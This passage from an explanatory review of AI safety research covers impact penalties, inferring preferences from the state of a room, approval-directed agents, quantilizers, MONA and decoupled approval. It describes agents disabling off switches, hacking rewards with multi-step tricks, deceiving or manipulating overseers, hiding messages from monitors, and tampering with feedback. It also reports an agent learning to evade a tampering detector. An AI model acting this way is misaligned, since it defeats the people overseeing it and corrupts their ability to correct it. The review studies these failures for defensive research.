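A third world tests whether the penalty depends on how much damage an action does. The shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent with no penalty scored 0. Agents with an older type of penalty also scored 0, because that penalty depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, and neither route allows this. Relative reachability scored close to 1.

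Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies extra goals, and the agent pays for changing its ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn under extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The full version of this agent passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests. An ordinary agent failed three, and relative reachability, with the older inaction baseline, failed two. Turner and colleagues attributed relative reachability's failures to the choice of baseline and to penalising only losses of ability, and they expected it to pass every test if it used their choices instead.

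The extra goals in these tests were random, and as few as five were enough to make the agent behave carefully. The agent had no information about which changes mattered to people, so this gives some reason to hope that "large" is a simpler concept than "bad".

One of the tests is a small version of Yudkowsky's abort button, in which the agent can disable its off switch and then reach its goal. An agent that is switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve almost every goal. A penalty only on losses of ability doesn't discourage this, but a penalty that also counts gains does. Krakovna and colleagues point out, however, that penalising gains can also discourage changes people want. The test also leaves out any machines the agent has already built, which Yudkowsky's button would have to stop too.

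### Which consequences are allowed

The sushi and vase failures resemble two much larger-scale dangers that Arbital describes. An agent might freeze its surroundings, for example by altering its programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done without it. Or it might offset the intended effect, for example by curing cancer and then killing enough people to keep the death rate constant. In the car example, it might interfere with people's eyesight so that nobody notices the pink.

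A better baseline stops the agent from breaking the vase, but it doesn't settle which consequences of its task the agent should allow. If the task is to paint cars pink, the agent should let people notice the new color but shouldn't use paint made of self-copying machines that keep spreading. If telling these effects apart requires knowing what people want, low impact loses the simplicity that made it appealing, and much of the problem still has to be solved by learning.

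Comparing each action with doing nothing also has problems. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it. Arbital describes a problem with two agents, each of which would finish the job if the other stopped. Each therefore concludes that its own work has almost no impact compared with doing nothing. Two painting robots on the same lot could both reason this way.

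Exact relative reachability is also hard to scale, because it compares every possible state with every other one. The garage's 40 cars, each either pink or not, give about a trillion states before the agent considers the paint, the floor or the people. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead. Attainable utility preservation avoids this comparison, but somebody still has to choose the extra goals, and random ones may not work as well outside a gridworld.

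### Preferences left in the room

An agent can try to work out which changes people mind, instead of penalising change in general. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on the fact that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In its example, Alice lives in a room with an unbroken vase in the middle. She asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The unbroken vase is evidence that she minds breaking vases, because otherwise she would probably have broken it already while crossing the room.

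Their method makes this into a calculation. Let θ stand for Alice's preferences, expressed as weights on features of the world such as the number of broken vases, and let s₀ be the state the robot finds. The robot uses a simulation of the room to consider everything Alice might have done beforehand:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The sum covers every history that ends in s₀. The calculation assumes that Alice usually, but not always, acts in line with her preferences. The robot looks for the θ under which the state it found is most probable, taking into account a prior over θ. It then adds the resulting reward to the one Alice specified, with a weight to balance the two.

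Shah and colleagues compared this with relative reachability and with a robot that followed only the specified reward:

| Test | Specified reward only | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no instruction to do so | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
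| Put a battery in the train, when the reward includes a running train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Put a battery in the train, when the reward leaves it out | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

The battery tests show the main advantage of inference. Using up a battery is irreversible, so the penalty discourages it. The robot that inferred preferences found one battery missing and the train still running, and concluded that Alice was willing to use batteries to keep it going.

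The last row shows the corresponding weakness. Alice never had a reason to walk near that vase, so the robot could learn nothing about her from the fact that it was intact. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes she might have taken that would have broken the vase, and it then avoided the vase. A penalty protects the vase whether or not anybody has shown that they care about it.

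Shah and colleagues designed these tests to illustrate the properties of their own method, so the number of successes in each column is weak evidence that inference is better overall. They also gave the robot a complete model of how the world works and a list of features that included broken vases, so the robot didn't have to discover that vases might matter.

Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to interfere with events in changing environments, because it treats the starting state as a guide to what people want. The toy train is some evidence against this, since the robot did not try to hold the train in place. But the train is an easier case than someone eating a meal, which can't be undone. The robot can infer from the simulation that the train moves whatever Alice prefers.

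Jeon and colleagues treat the state of the world as one more kind of evidence about a person's preferences. In their example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is in perfect condition, which suggests that people have deliberately avoided walking on it. An act-based agent could use such evidence as it uses the garage owner's words, to better estimate how the owner would rate each step. If a customer's car has been sitting next to an open tin of pink paint for a week, the owner probably doesn't want it pink.

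But the owner's cars have been sitting there too, and the owner has just asked for them to be painted. Shah and colleagues recognise this conflict. The preferences that a robot infers from a room usually favour leaving things as they are, while an instruction is usually to change something. They provisionally resolve the conflict by adding the two rewards together, and suggest that the robot could instead tell Alice about it and ask her.

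Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the method to simulated robots, for which it is impossible to list every history. They trained one model to work backwards from the observed state and another to find useful features, so nobody had to write the features by hand. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method could learn to reproduce the skill. This is evidence that the inference can scale, but mainly for learning skills, not for avoiding side effects. Lindner and colleagues also note that a messy room doesn't show how clean its owner wants it, because he may have been too busy to tidy up.

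### What small worlds can show

Gridworlds are most useful for exposing failures. If a penalty makes an agent take away somebody's lunch in a world of a few dozen squares, there is little reason to trust that penalty in a real restaurant. Researchers can also find the cause easily, because they can change the baseline and keep everything else the same. Success in a gridworld is less informative. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these failures a bare minimum, and acknowledge that there may be bad incentives they haven't thought of.

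Human judgement also entered these tests through the choice of how heavily to weight each penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of this weight, β, for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on the hidden measure of performance. Shah and colleagues tuned the corresponding weight for all the methods they compared. A designer outside the laboratory has no hidden measure and would have to choose the weight by watching the agent and deciding which side effects were acceptable, which is quite close to overseeing it.

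Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless expected a built-in penalty to be more robust than learning from human oversight. An agent that learns from people's reactions may fail to generalize to unfamiliar settings, and it is hard to know in advance how varied its training must be. This reasoning directly answers Christiano, but their experiments did not test it, because they compared penalties only with each other and with no penalty. They also thought the two approaches could be combined, for example by using human feedback to decide which lost options matter most.

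Recent work on language-model agents gives another reason to doubt that size is the right thing to measure. *Low impact* measures how much an agent changes, whereas *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as changes to stored data that the user didn't authorise. Its benchmark of 201 tasks specifies which objects and fields an agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. Deleting a thousand files can therefore be harmless if the user asked for it, while sending one unwanted message counts as damage. What the user has authorised also depends on the state of the system, so an agent can't work it out from the instruction alone.

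*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) combines the two approaches but does not compare them. Its penalty is modelled on attainable utility preservation, with overseers' scores in place of extra goals.

Arbital suggests using an impact measure more modestly, to decide what to ask people about. The agent would list the effects of its plan in order of size and show the largest to its operators. This would suit an act-based agent with a plan too long for the garage owner to read. The measure would only need to flag the customer's pink car and the splashed van, and the owner would decide which was a mistake. The measure would still miss a small change that matters a lot to the owner, such as a scratch on the antique.

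## Theoretical arguments on whether judging steps makes an agent safer

Any agent will have some mistaken beliefs about what people want. Christiano's main argument for act-based agents is that these mistakes do less damage when an agent predicts how people would rate each step than when it pursues a goal.

### The crater

An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to hide the error and resist correction, because a corrected agent would stop pursuing that goal. Christiano thinks an act-based agent would have to misunderstand people very badly to have the same reasons. An approval-directed agent needs only a vague understanding of people to know not to kill its user. That understanding is also enough for the other two act-based designs, since the user would neither take this action nor want it as a means to anything else. He writes that even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh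 tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

On Arbital, he pictures the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with a huge crater of "good enough" behaviour around the right interpretation. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which eventually leads it to the right interpretation. The garage owner's agent can therefore be wrong about the customer's car, the budget and the shade of pink, as long as it knows that owners want their agents to consult them honestly.

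Christiano extends this to errors in how the agent reasons. A goal-directed agent with a bad decision rule, or an odd attitude to infinite quantities, might keep it forever because it looks fine by the agent's own standards. An act-based agent can start with the same flaw and later drop it because people tell it to. Christiano calls this a central advantage of the approach.

Christiano also expects a careless overseer to do limited harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do listless work, which people will soon notice, rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Christiano makes an exception for cases where Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal the problem. But a careless Hugh could also approve of such actions by accident, for instance by giving high ratings to cheerful progress reports and never looking at the cars.

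### Learning the wrong rule

Yudkowsky doubted that people's approval could be predicted safely. According to Christiano's summary on Arbital, Yudkowsky expected a predictor to learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. The predictor's model of what people value and how they reason would differ from the truth, though the difference might not show in ordinary cases. In an unusual case, the best step under that model might kill the users, and the predictor would still predict that they approve of it.

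For example, suppose an agent has seen the garage owner approve a thousand steps, all of which made money. Both "she approves of whatever makes money" and "she approves of honest ways to make money" fit all these cases, but only the first rule implies that she would approve of burning down the rival garage across the road if doing so made money.

Christiano was "not impressed by this objection". The prediction would be plainly false, so the dispute is about how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is false, or at least uncertain. People find the prediction comically bad, but he acknowledged that this might be partly because they are predicting other people.

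The agent may avoid the arson even if it thinks the wrong rule is more likely, as long as it gives the right one enough weight. Suppose the owner would rate the arson 1 under the money rule and 0 under the honest rule, and would rate a question at 0.99 under either, in line with Christiano's advice to mark needless caution down only slightly. If the agent gives the honest rule more than a 1% chance, it will ask her before acting. If she rated questions at 0.8, the threshold would be 20%.

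Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, gave another reason for optimism in her notes on a conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Designers can test a prediction of what someone will soon say against what the person then says, which lets them find the good predictors in a mixture of good and bad ones. They have no similar test for whether a machine's concept of a paperclip is right. Soares agreed this was an advantage, and thought predictions of people would probably be the best basis for goals in the first powerful general AI systems.

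Yudkowsky's objection concerns extraordinary cases, though, which these tests mostly don't cover. An overseer can rate a step that nobody has taken, so the owner can say what she thinks of arson before the agent ever attempts it, but only if somebody thinks of the case. The objection therefore still applies to situations that neither the overseer nor the agent recognises as unusual.

### Searching for the highest rating

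In a comment under Christiano's essay on Arbital, AI safety researcher Ryan Carey accepted the crater argument for an agent that picks from the sort of actions people take, because a slightly wrong choice would still be a fairly ordinary action. He rejected it for an agent that optimises, because a search for the highest score can end at an extreme step that nobody foresaw.

Suppose an agent considers a million steps, and its predictor of user approval is right about all of them except 100 harmful ones, which it rates above all the others. The predictor is right about 99.99% of the steps, but an agent that takes the highest-rated step does harm every time.

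Taylor's quantilizer reduces this risk by picking at random from the top fraction of its options. The options come from a distribution that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. If the million steps above are equally likely, the top 1% contains 10,000 steps, including the 100 harmful ones, so the quantilizer does harm 1% of the time. Someone picking at random from the whole million would do harm 0.01% of the time.

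A quantilizer that keeps only the top 1% of a distribution can make any action at most 100 times as likely as before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, explains that the expected cost of relying on the quantilizer is therefore at most 100 times that of relying on the original distribution. For the top 10%, the limit is 10 times.

These limits help only if the original actions are very safe, and they apply to a single choice. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence could become up to ten billion times more likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Painting 40 cars takes far more than ten steps, so this is a serious weakness for an agent that chooses each step separately.

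*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how small the top fraction should be. Making the fraction smaller seems to improve performance but increase the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer that builds other agents also has no special reason to make them quantilizers. MIRI was more hopeful about one version of this problem, arguing that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand the job to an agent that maximises if doing so is bizarre under the trusted distribution.

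Carey (2019) later tested the idea in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, using three simulated games with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, though the real aim was to stay upright and travel. An agent trained to maximise the reward leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, such an agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely.

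Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximising agents in all three games, measured by what the designer wanted. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they used the top 1% of the human examples. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one of the three where quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee. Carey proved that quantilization offers the best guarantee when the reward may greatly overstate how well the agent is doing but can understate it only by a limited amount. If the reward can understate it without limit, imitation or straightforward optimisation offers a better guarantee.

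Carey's original objection is correct about Arthur as Christiano first described him, because Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. The objection is much weaker against an imitation learner. An approval-directed agent could also avoid much of the problem by considering only steps a person might take and choosing at random among the better-rated ones, but it would then miss good steps that no person would think of.

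### Steps that deceive the overseer

A step can also get too high a rating by misleading the person who rates it. One reader of Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh, the overseer, separately for everything Arthur, the agent, could do. Each simulated Hugh reads a description and turns a dial to show his approval. The reader expected a search for the highest rating to find a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

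A reply pointed out that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences. The description of a thousand-step plan has room for a lot of persuasion, which can raise Hugh's rating of the rest of the plan. If he rates one action at a time, a plan to fool him at step ten doesn't raise his rating of step one, because he rates step one before he has been fooled. Similarly, the owner might be fooled by a glossy 50-page proposal to repaint the whole street, but she would probably refuse the first step, ordering 5,000 litres of paint.

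In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of notes on the sceptics and Christiano's answers, Rice says that a harmful sequence of actions can still get through if each action earns high approval. Rice also notes that much depends on what counts as one action, because Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action. Even a narrower step, such as sending an email, can be long enough to contain a convincing lie.

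Christiano also answers that Arthur's internal decisions should be approval-directed. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to do a calculation. An agent that only maximises Hugh's approval does it if it will help find a highly rated action, including one that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand it. An internally approval-directed agent does it only if Hugh would approve of the calculation itself. Hugh would not approve of a search for gaps in his own understanding, so the agent doesn't make one.

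Arthur can't judge every operation this way, because working out whether Hugh approves of moving data around would itself require moving data around. Christiano accepts this. The lowest-level operations just follow the program or a simple rule of thumb, as they do in a goal-directed agent.

Another reader objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors from judging Arthur's actions to judging his thoughts. This seems right if Hugh understands the thoughts no better than the actions. But thoughts can be easier to judge. The owner may not notice that an email about paint prices is misleading, but she would easily object to the thought "she won't check the invoice". The reply was that Hugh should be smarter than the process that generates the options, but that even then a long enough search will find options he judges badly. The reply also described internal approval as not really relevant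 to AI built by scaling up existing methods. That is a large concession, since a neural network's internal steps are mostly arithmetic that nobody could approve or disapprove of.

Rating steps individually is a good defence against plans that deceive the overseer gradually, at least if the early steps look bad or pointless on their own, but a poor one against deception that takes only a single step.

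### Goals inside the predictor

All of this assumes that Arthur can predict Hugh. In the conversation Taylor recorded, Soares argued that because people make plans to get what they want, a system able to predict them must do some planning of its own. The agent might look approval-directed from outside but contain a goal-directed part that its designers didn't intend and don't understand. If the predictor simulates planning agents in enough detail, those agents might try to escape.

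Taylor explained the argument with a hard maths question. A person's answer is probably correct, so to predict it, the predictor may have to divide the problem into parts and solve each one. It then has to decide which lines of thought are worth pursuing, so it is planning about as well as the person, though perhaps in a very different way. Taylor gave the example of a predictor that plans well but is mediocre at inferring the person's goal, though she said this was not necessarily the most likely problem. It might predict plans correctly throughout training and later produce an excellent plan for the wrong goal. She thought a fairly accurate predictor might be unsafe, although a very accurate one would be safe.

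A participant in the discussion compared predicting people to predicting the weather. A program can learn to forecast rain without built-in weather faculties, and it might likewise learn an approximate model of a person without built-in planning. Taylor replied that a forecaster can do fairly well with primitive planning, but she didn't expect primitive planning to be enough for predicting someone who spends more than an hour on new research.

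Christiano thought the argument was "mostly right" as far as it went, and that a predictor of intelligent behaviour found by search would probably contain some goal-directed reasoning that nobody designed. Soares and Yudkowsky concluded that researchers should first develop a better theory of rational choice, so that the machine's reasoning would be sound. Christiano disagreed, arguing that an agent that defers to people can survive unsound reasoning for a while, and that a faulty decision rule is a mild problem compared with a predictor that works against its users.

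That reply deals with a predictor that reasons badly, but not with one that reasons well towards the wrong goal. Taylor saw internal approval, in which people supervise the steps of the planning, as an attempt to solve the second problem. This approach runs into the same difficulty with neural networks as before.

The risk also depends on which ratings the agent has to predict. Christiano mentions a suggestion that designers can directly train a machine to do, without planning, whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second. The owner's reaction to poisonous paint is nearly that quick. But Arthur is supposed to predict what Hugh would say after considering an action at length, and predicting a judgement that takes Hugh several hours seems to require planning. Giving the imagined Hugh more time to think makes his ratings wiser but also strengthens this objection.

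### Ngo's arguments

In 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that rating steps makes training much harder without a clear gain in safety. He was writing about myopic optimization, which means training each action only on its own immediate reward, such as approval.

Myopic optimization makes the overseer's job harder, because she must know in advance which actions will lead to a good result instead of only recognising the result. Ngo's example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players after training on who won each game. He wrote that the project would have taken years or decades longer if its designers had needed to understand the advantages of each move.

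He then argued that the two kinds of training reward the same behaviour. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. Let s′ be the situation that follows and a′ an action the agent could take there. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For any approval function, there is a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

under which an agent that plans ahead will prefer the same actions. Suppose the owner rates buying tape at 0.9, the best step after that at 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The reward for buying tape is 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of what follows, 0.72, and gets 0.9 again. If the owner's ratings reflect distant consequences, both agents have to think about distant consequences to do well. Ngo concluded that myopic training need not produce a short-sighted agent.

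Rohin Shah, who led the work on the unbroken vase, agreed with this conclusion and with the point about the overseer's extra work. He defended approval for another reason, arguing that a small error in an outcome-based reward can encourage a catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably won't. He cited a well-known case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. He thought a person rating each action would not have approved.

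Some invented numbers show how the errors differ. Suppose each circle earns 0.1 by mistake and γ is 0.99 per circle. Circling forever is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the boat never finishes a race that is worth 5. If an overseer instead rates a turn 0.1 too high, the boat takes that turn only if it was already within 0.1 of the best one. Ngo's formula doesn't bring the problem back, because of the term it subtracts at each step. Going round again can't push the total above the original rating. His equivalence is correct, but the rewards it produces are unlike the ones designers usually write. (The theorem on control incentives in the next section makes a related difference exact.)

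Alex Turner, one of the designers of attainable utility preservation, thought the equivalence proved too much, because even an agent that acts at random is following the best policy for some reward, and nobody expects it to seek power. He also thought a dangerous plan would need many separate approval ratings to be wrong in ways that fit together.

Ngo answered that they could fit together easily if they all came from the same judgement about consequences. Suppose an overseer approves of actions she expects to lead to more berries. Gaining power leads to more berries, so she will approve of that too. Shah replied that she would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo pointed out that, if she noticed this equally well, she could also penalise it in an outcome-based reward. Shah answered that people are better at giving approval than at specifying rewards. Neither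 had much evidence for this, and later sections cover how well people rate steps in practice.

Ngo also argued that judging steps would not prevent manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the book as a whole contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge how promising the first paragraph is, the overseer has to predict the rest. If she predicts it in enough detail, she in effect reads the propaganda and is swayed by it. But an overseer who can't predict in that much detail also can't supervise difficult work such as building a rocket, where she has to approve the right nuts and bolts months before the agent uses them.

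Evan Hubinger, another researcher, replied that this doesn't apply to an agent trained to imitate its overseer, because nobody then judges the agent's output by its consequences. Ngo accepted the point but doubted that such agents could compete with others. He also discussed letting the overseer watch everything that happens and then rate the steps. This makes her job easier, but if the agent's first ten actions fool her about the result, she will approve of all ten. An overseer who rates each step without seeing what it led to avoids this problem, but has less information to judge by.

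Ngo and Shah came to agree on where they disagreed. Shah thought that people often rate actions by habits and rules of thumb, without estimating consequences, and that the overseer could be more intelligent than the agent. Ngo thought that for new and difficult work the overseer would have to estimate consequences, and so might as well look at the real ones. None of the replies refutes Ngo's argument about cost. His claim that approval doesn't improve safety is weaker, because errors in approval don't add up over time the way errors in an ordinary reward can.

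### The limit of the overseer's foresight

Christiano had accepted the same drawback years earlier. An act-based agent has only as much foresight as its user, so users have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. One critic compared serving people's short-term preferences to giving an ape access to the controls of nuclear missiles.

On Arbital, Christiano argues that judging an AI's steps is less demanding than it sounds. The user only has to be "within striking distance" of the AI, and it seems fine to him if a person needs a few days to evaluate a decision the AI makes in a few seconds. Users can also delegate the judging to people they trust, as they already do with the engineers at large companies. Most importantly, they can get help from other AI systems, including other act-based agents. He hoped human abilities would grow alongside the machines' abilities, and intended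 the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote.

In the exchange with Ngo, Shah described how an overseer could stay more capable than the agent it trains. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and the judge and one system together oversee the other. This combination is slow, so people would use it to train a fast agent to do the work. The agent could become better than any person while remaining weaker than its overseer. It could also find strategies that its overseer hadn't thought of, if the overseer would have found them with enough effort.

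An overseer who is smarter than the agent may still misjudge its steps if the agent knows something the overseer can't see. Christiano's example is an output with a secret message hidden in it. The overseer would strongly object to the message but can't tell the output apart from a harmless random one, even though the agent that produced it might know the message is there. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem, and wrote that he would feel very good about building up approval-directed agents in stages if somebody solved it.

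Strengthening the overseer also means occasionally replacing him. Christiano wanted to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both gradually, with each overseer approving the next. Another reader of his essay worried that a manipulator might persuade the overseer, Hugh, to hand over the job, and thought this much more likely than someone influencing each of Hugh's decisions separately. Handing over the job is a single step, and Hugh may find it hard to judge because the new overseer is supposed to understand things he doesn't.

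## The mathematics of approval and outcome reward

Five years after his exchange with Ngo, Rohin Shah was the senior author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which put parts of the argument into mathematical form. The paper describes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It uses the myopic training that Ngo criticised, so the agent's foresight has to come from an overseer who rates how useful each step will be later.

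### Two objectives

Let s₁ be the situation in which the agent acts, a₁ its action, and r(s₁, a₁) the reward that follows at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is the discount on later rewards, as in Ngo's formula. MONA trains the agent to maximise

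r(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁)

Here A is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without observing what the action led to.

An invented example shows the difference. A camera in a garage counts cars that look pink, and the agent earns 1 for each new one. The agent can buy paint and then turn one white car pink per step for 40 steps, or it can fit pink bulbs in the ceiling and then switch them on, so that the camera counts all 40 white cars at once. Neither buying paint nor fitting bulbs earns anything immediately. At γ = 0.99, fitting the bulbs is worth 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 to an ordinary agent, and buying paint is worth about 32.8 because most of the cars are counted much later, so the agent fits the bulbs.

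MONA leaves the later cars out of the sum. If the owner rates buying paint at 0.9 and fitting pink bulbs at 0.1, the agent buys the paint. This works even if she doesn't recognize the trick, as long as she thinks fitting bulbs is a poor way to start a paint job.

### Hacks of one step and of several

Farquhar and colleagues define single-step reward hacking as taking an undesired action that receives a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The bulb trick is a multi-step hack, since pink bulbs earn nothing in the dark and the camera records 40 white cars under ordinary bulbs.

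MONA addresses only multi-step hacks. If somebody left pink bulbs in the ceiling after a party, switching on the lights earns 40 in a single step. The agent will do it unless the owner rates it below −39.1, and no owner would rate switching on a light that low. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they already believe, a hack that takes only one reply.

They think multi-step hacks are usually harder to detect. There are more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long strategy can lead to situations that no overseer has seen before. They acknowledge that this argument is pragmatic. It also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent can send a contractor one message ordering pink bulbs and asking him to switch them on, the same trick takes a single step. Designers therefore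 have to keep each step small enough that it can be evaluated accurately and the agent can't use it to do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

### What the agent has a reason to control

The main theorem in *MONA* concerns the things an agent could gain by controlling. It uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing directly influences another. Cut down to three steps, the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning is

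a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃

with a further arrow from each state to its reward: s₁ → r₁, s₂ → r₂ and s₃ → r₃. (In this diagram, s₁ is the state that the first action produces.) All three rewards count towards the agent's score. The diagram for MONA has an extra arrow, s₁ → A₁, from the first state to the overseer's approval, and only r₁ and A₁ count when training adjusts the first action.

An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get a higher score by controlling that thing directly. According to an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, it has one exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to part of the score. The ordinary agent has such a chain through every later state, for example a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → r₂. The MONA agent has only a₁ → s₁ → r₁ and a₁ → s₁ → A₁. An ordinary agent therefore has an incentive to control all present and later states and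 rewards, while a MONA agent has one only for the present state, reward and approval (Theorem 3.1).

In the garage, the ordinary agent fits pink bulbs because of what happens in s₂, when the lights come on. The MONA agent doesn't have that incentive, but it still has an incentive to influence the present rating. For example, it might attach a note to its proposal claiming that pink light helps paint dry evenly, and the owner might then rate the bulbs at 0.95.

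The diagram also shows why the overseer has to rate a step without seeing its results. If the owner waits until the lights are on and then rates the bulbs by the camera's count, this adds the arrow s₂ → A₁. A chain then runs from the action through s₂ to the score, which restores the incentive.

The theorem describes what training rewards, which is not always what the agent does. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent could carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the first step happens to earn a high rating for another reason. A model might also pursue hacks that MONA does not encourage because of a "character" it learned elsewhere in training. They think an accidental hack is much less dangerous than one found through training, because it is hard to stumble on a long plan that looks good but isn't.

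### Looking a few steps ahead

A designer can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In the M-step version of MONA, the agent adds up its rewards over the next M steps, then adds one approval rating for the point where the sum ends. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable but gives it more opportunities to hack its reward. In the garage example, a horizon of two steps is already too long, because it includes both fitting the bulbs and switching on the lights.

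Cutting off future reward has a different effect from discounting it. With γ = 0.5, fitting the bulbs is worth 20 to an ordinary agent and buying paint is worth about 1, so the agent still chooses the bulbs. A one-step horizon removes the 20.

With longer horizons, rewards beyond the cut-off can still indirectly affect how an action is scored. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead. It considers the third reward when choosing its second action, so that reward affects what happens at step two, and therefore the score of the first action. Farquhar and colleagues call the effect hard to predict but probably more benign than ordinary optimisation.

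Looking further ahead doesn't always earn an agent more reward. In their counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the most possible, and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The first agent compares only the first rewards and takes the path that starts with 1, while the second compares two-step totals of −9 and 9 and takes the path that ends in −100. Because of cases like this, they could not prove that a shorter horizon rules out a particular class of hacks.

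### Protecting the present rating

Theorem 3.1 leaves the agent with a reason to interfere with the rating of its current step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, had already proposed a way to remove some of that incentive. (Ngo was one of the authors.)

Suppose an agent can either paint a car or press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating it receives. The car's owner would rate painting at 0.9 and pressing the button at 0.1. If the agent always receives a rating for the action it has just taken, it gets 0.9 for painting and 10.1 for pressing, so it learns to press the button.

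In the simplest solution, the agent proposes each action and waits for the rating before acting, so the action can't affect the rating. But then a person has to be present at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query. Training uses the rating only to make the query action more or less likely. If the agent presses the button a fraction p of the time, the average rating is 0.9 + 10p for queries about painting and 0.1 + 10p for queries about pressing, so painting stays ahead by 0.8 however often the agent presses the button.

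The general argument is short. Let k be the query, c the amount that tampering adds to the rating, and g(k) the change to the network's numbers that would make k more likely. The average training update is

E[(A(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[A(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The last term separates because c depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. E[g(k)] is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so tampering doesn't change the average update. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result for Q-learning, in which the agent estimates a value for each action. That version needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, and without it the agent can end up tampering.

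They tested these methods in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks to change it. The approval agents in this table use policy gradients, the kind of training analysed above:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
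| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from short-sightedness, and decoupling added a smaller amount. The agent trained on approval of its own actions tampered only when it found the blocks on its way to the apples, much like the agent that finds pink bulbs already in the ceiling. Uesato and colleagues found that the detector caught all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time.

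These results are averages over only two training runs. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people, so the experiment assumes an accurate overseer. People might find decoupled ratings harder to give than ordinary ones, since they have to imagine the results of actions the agent didn't take.

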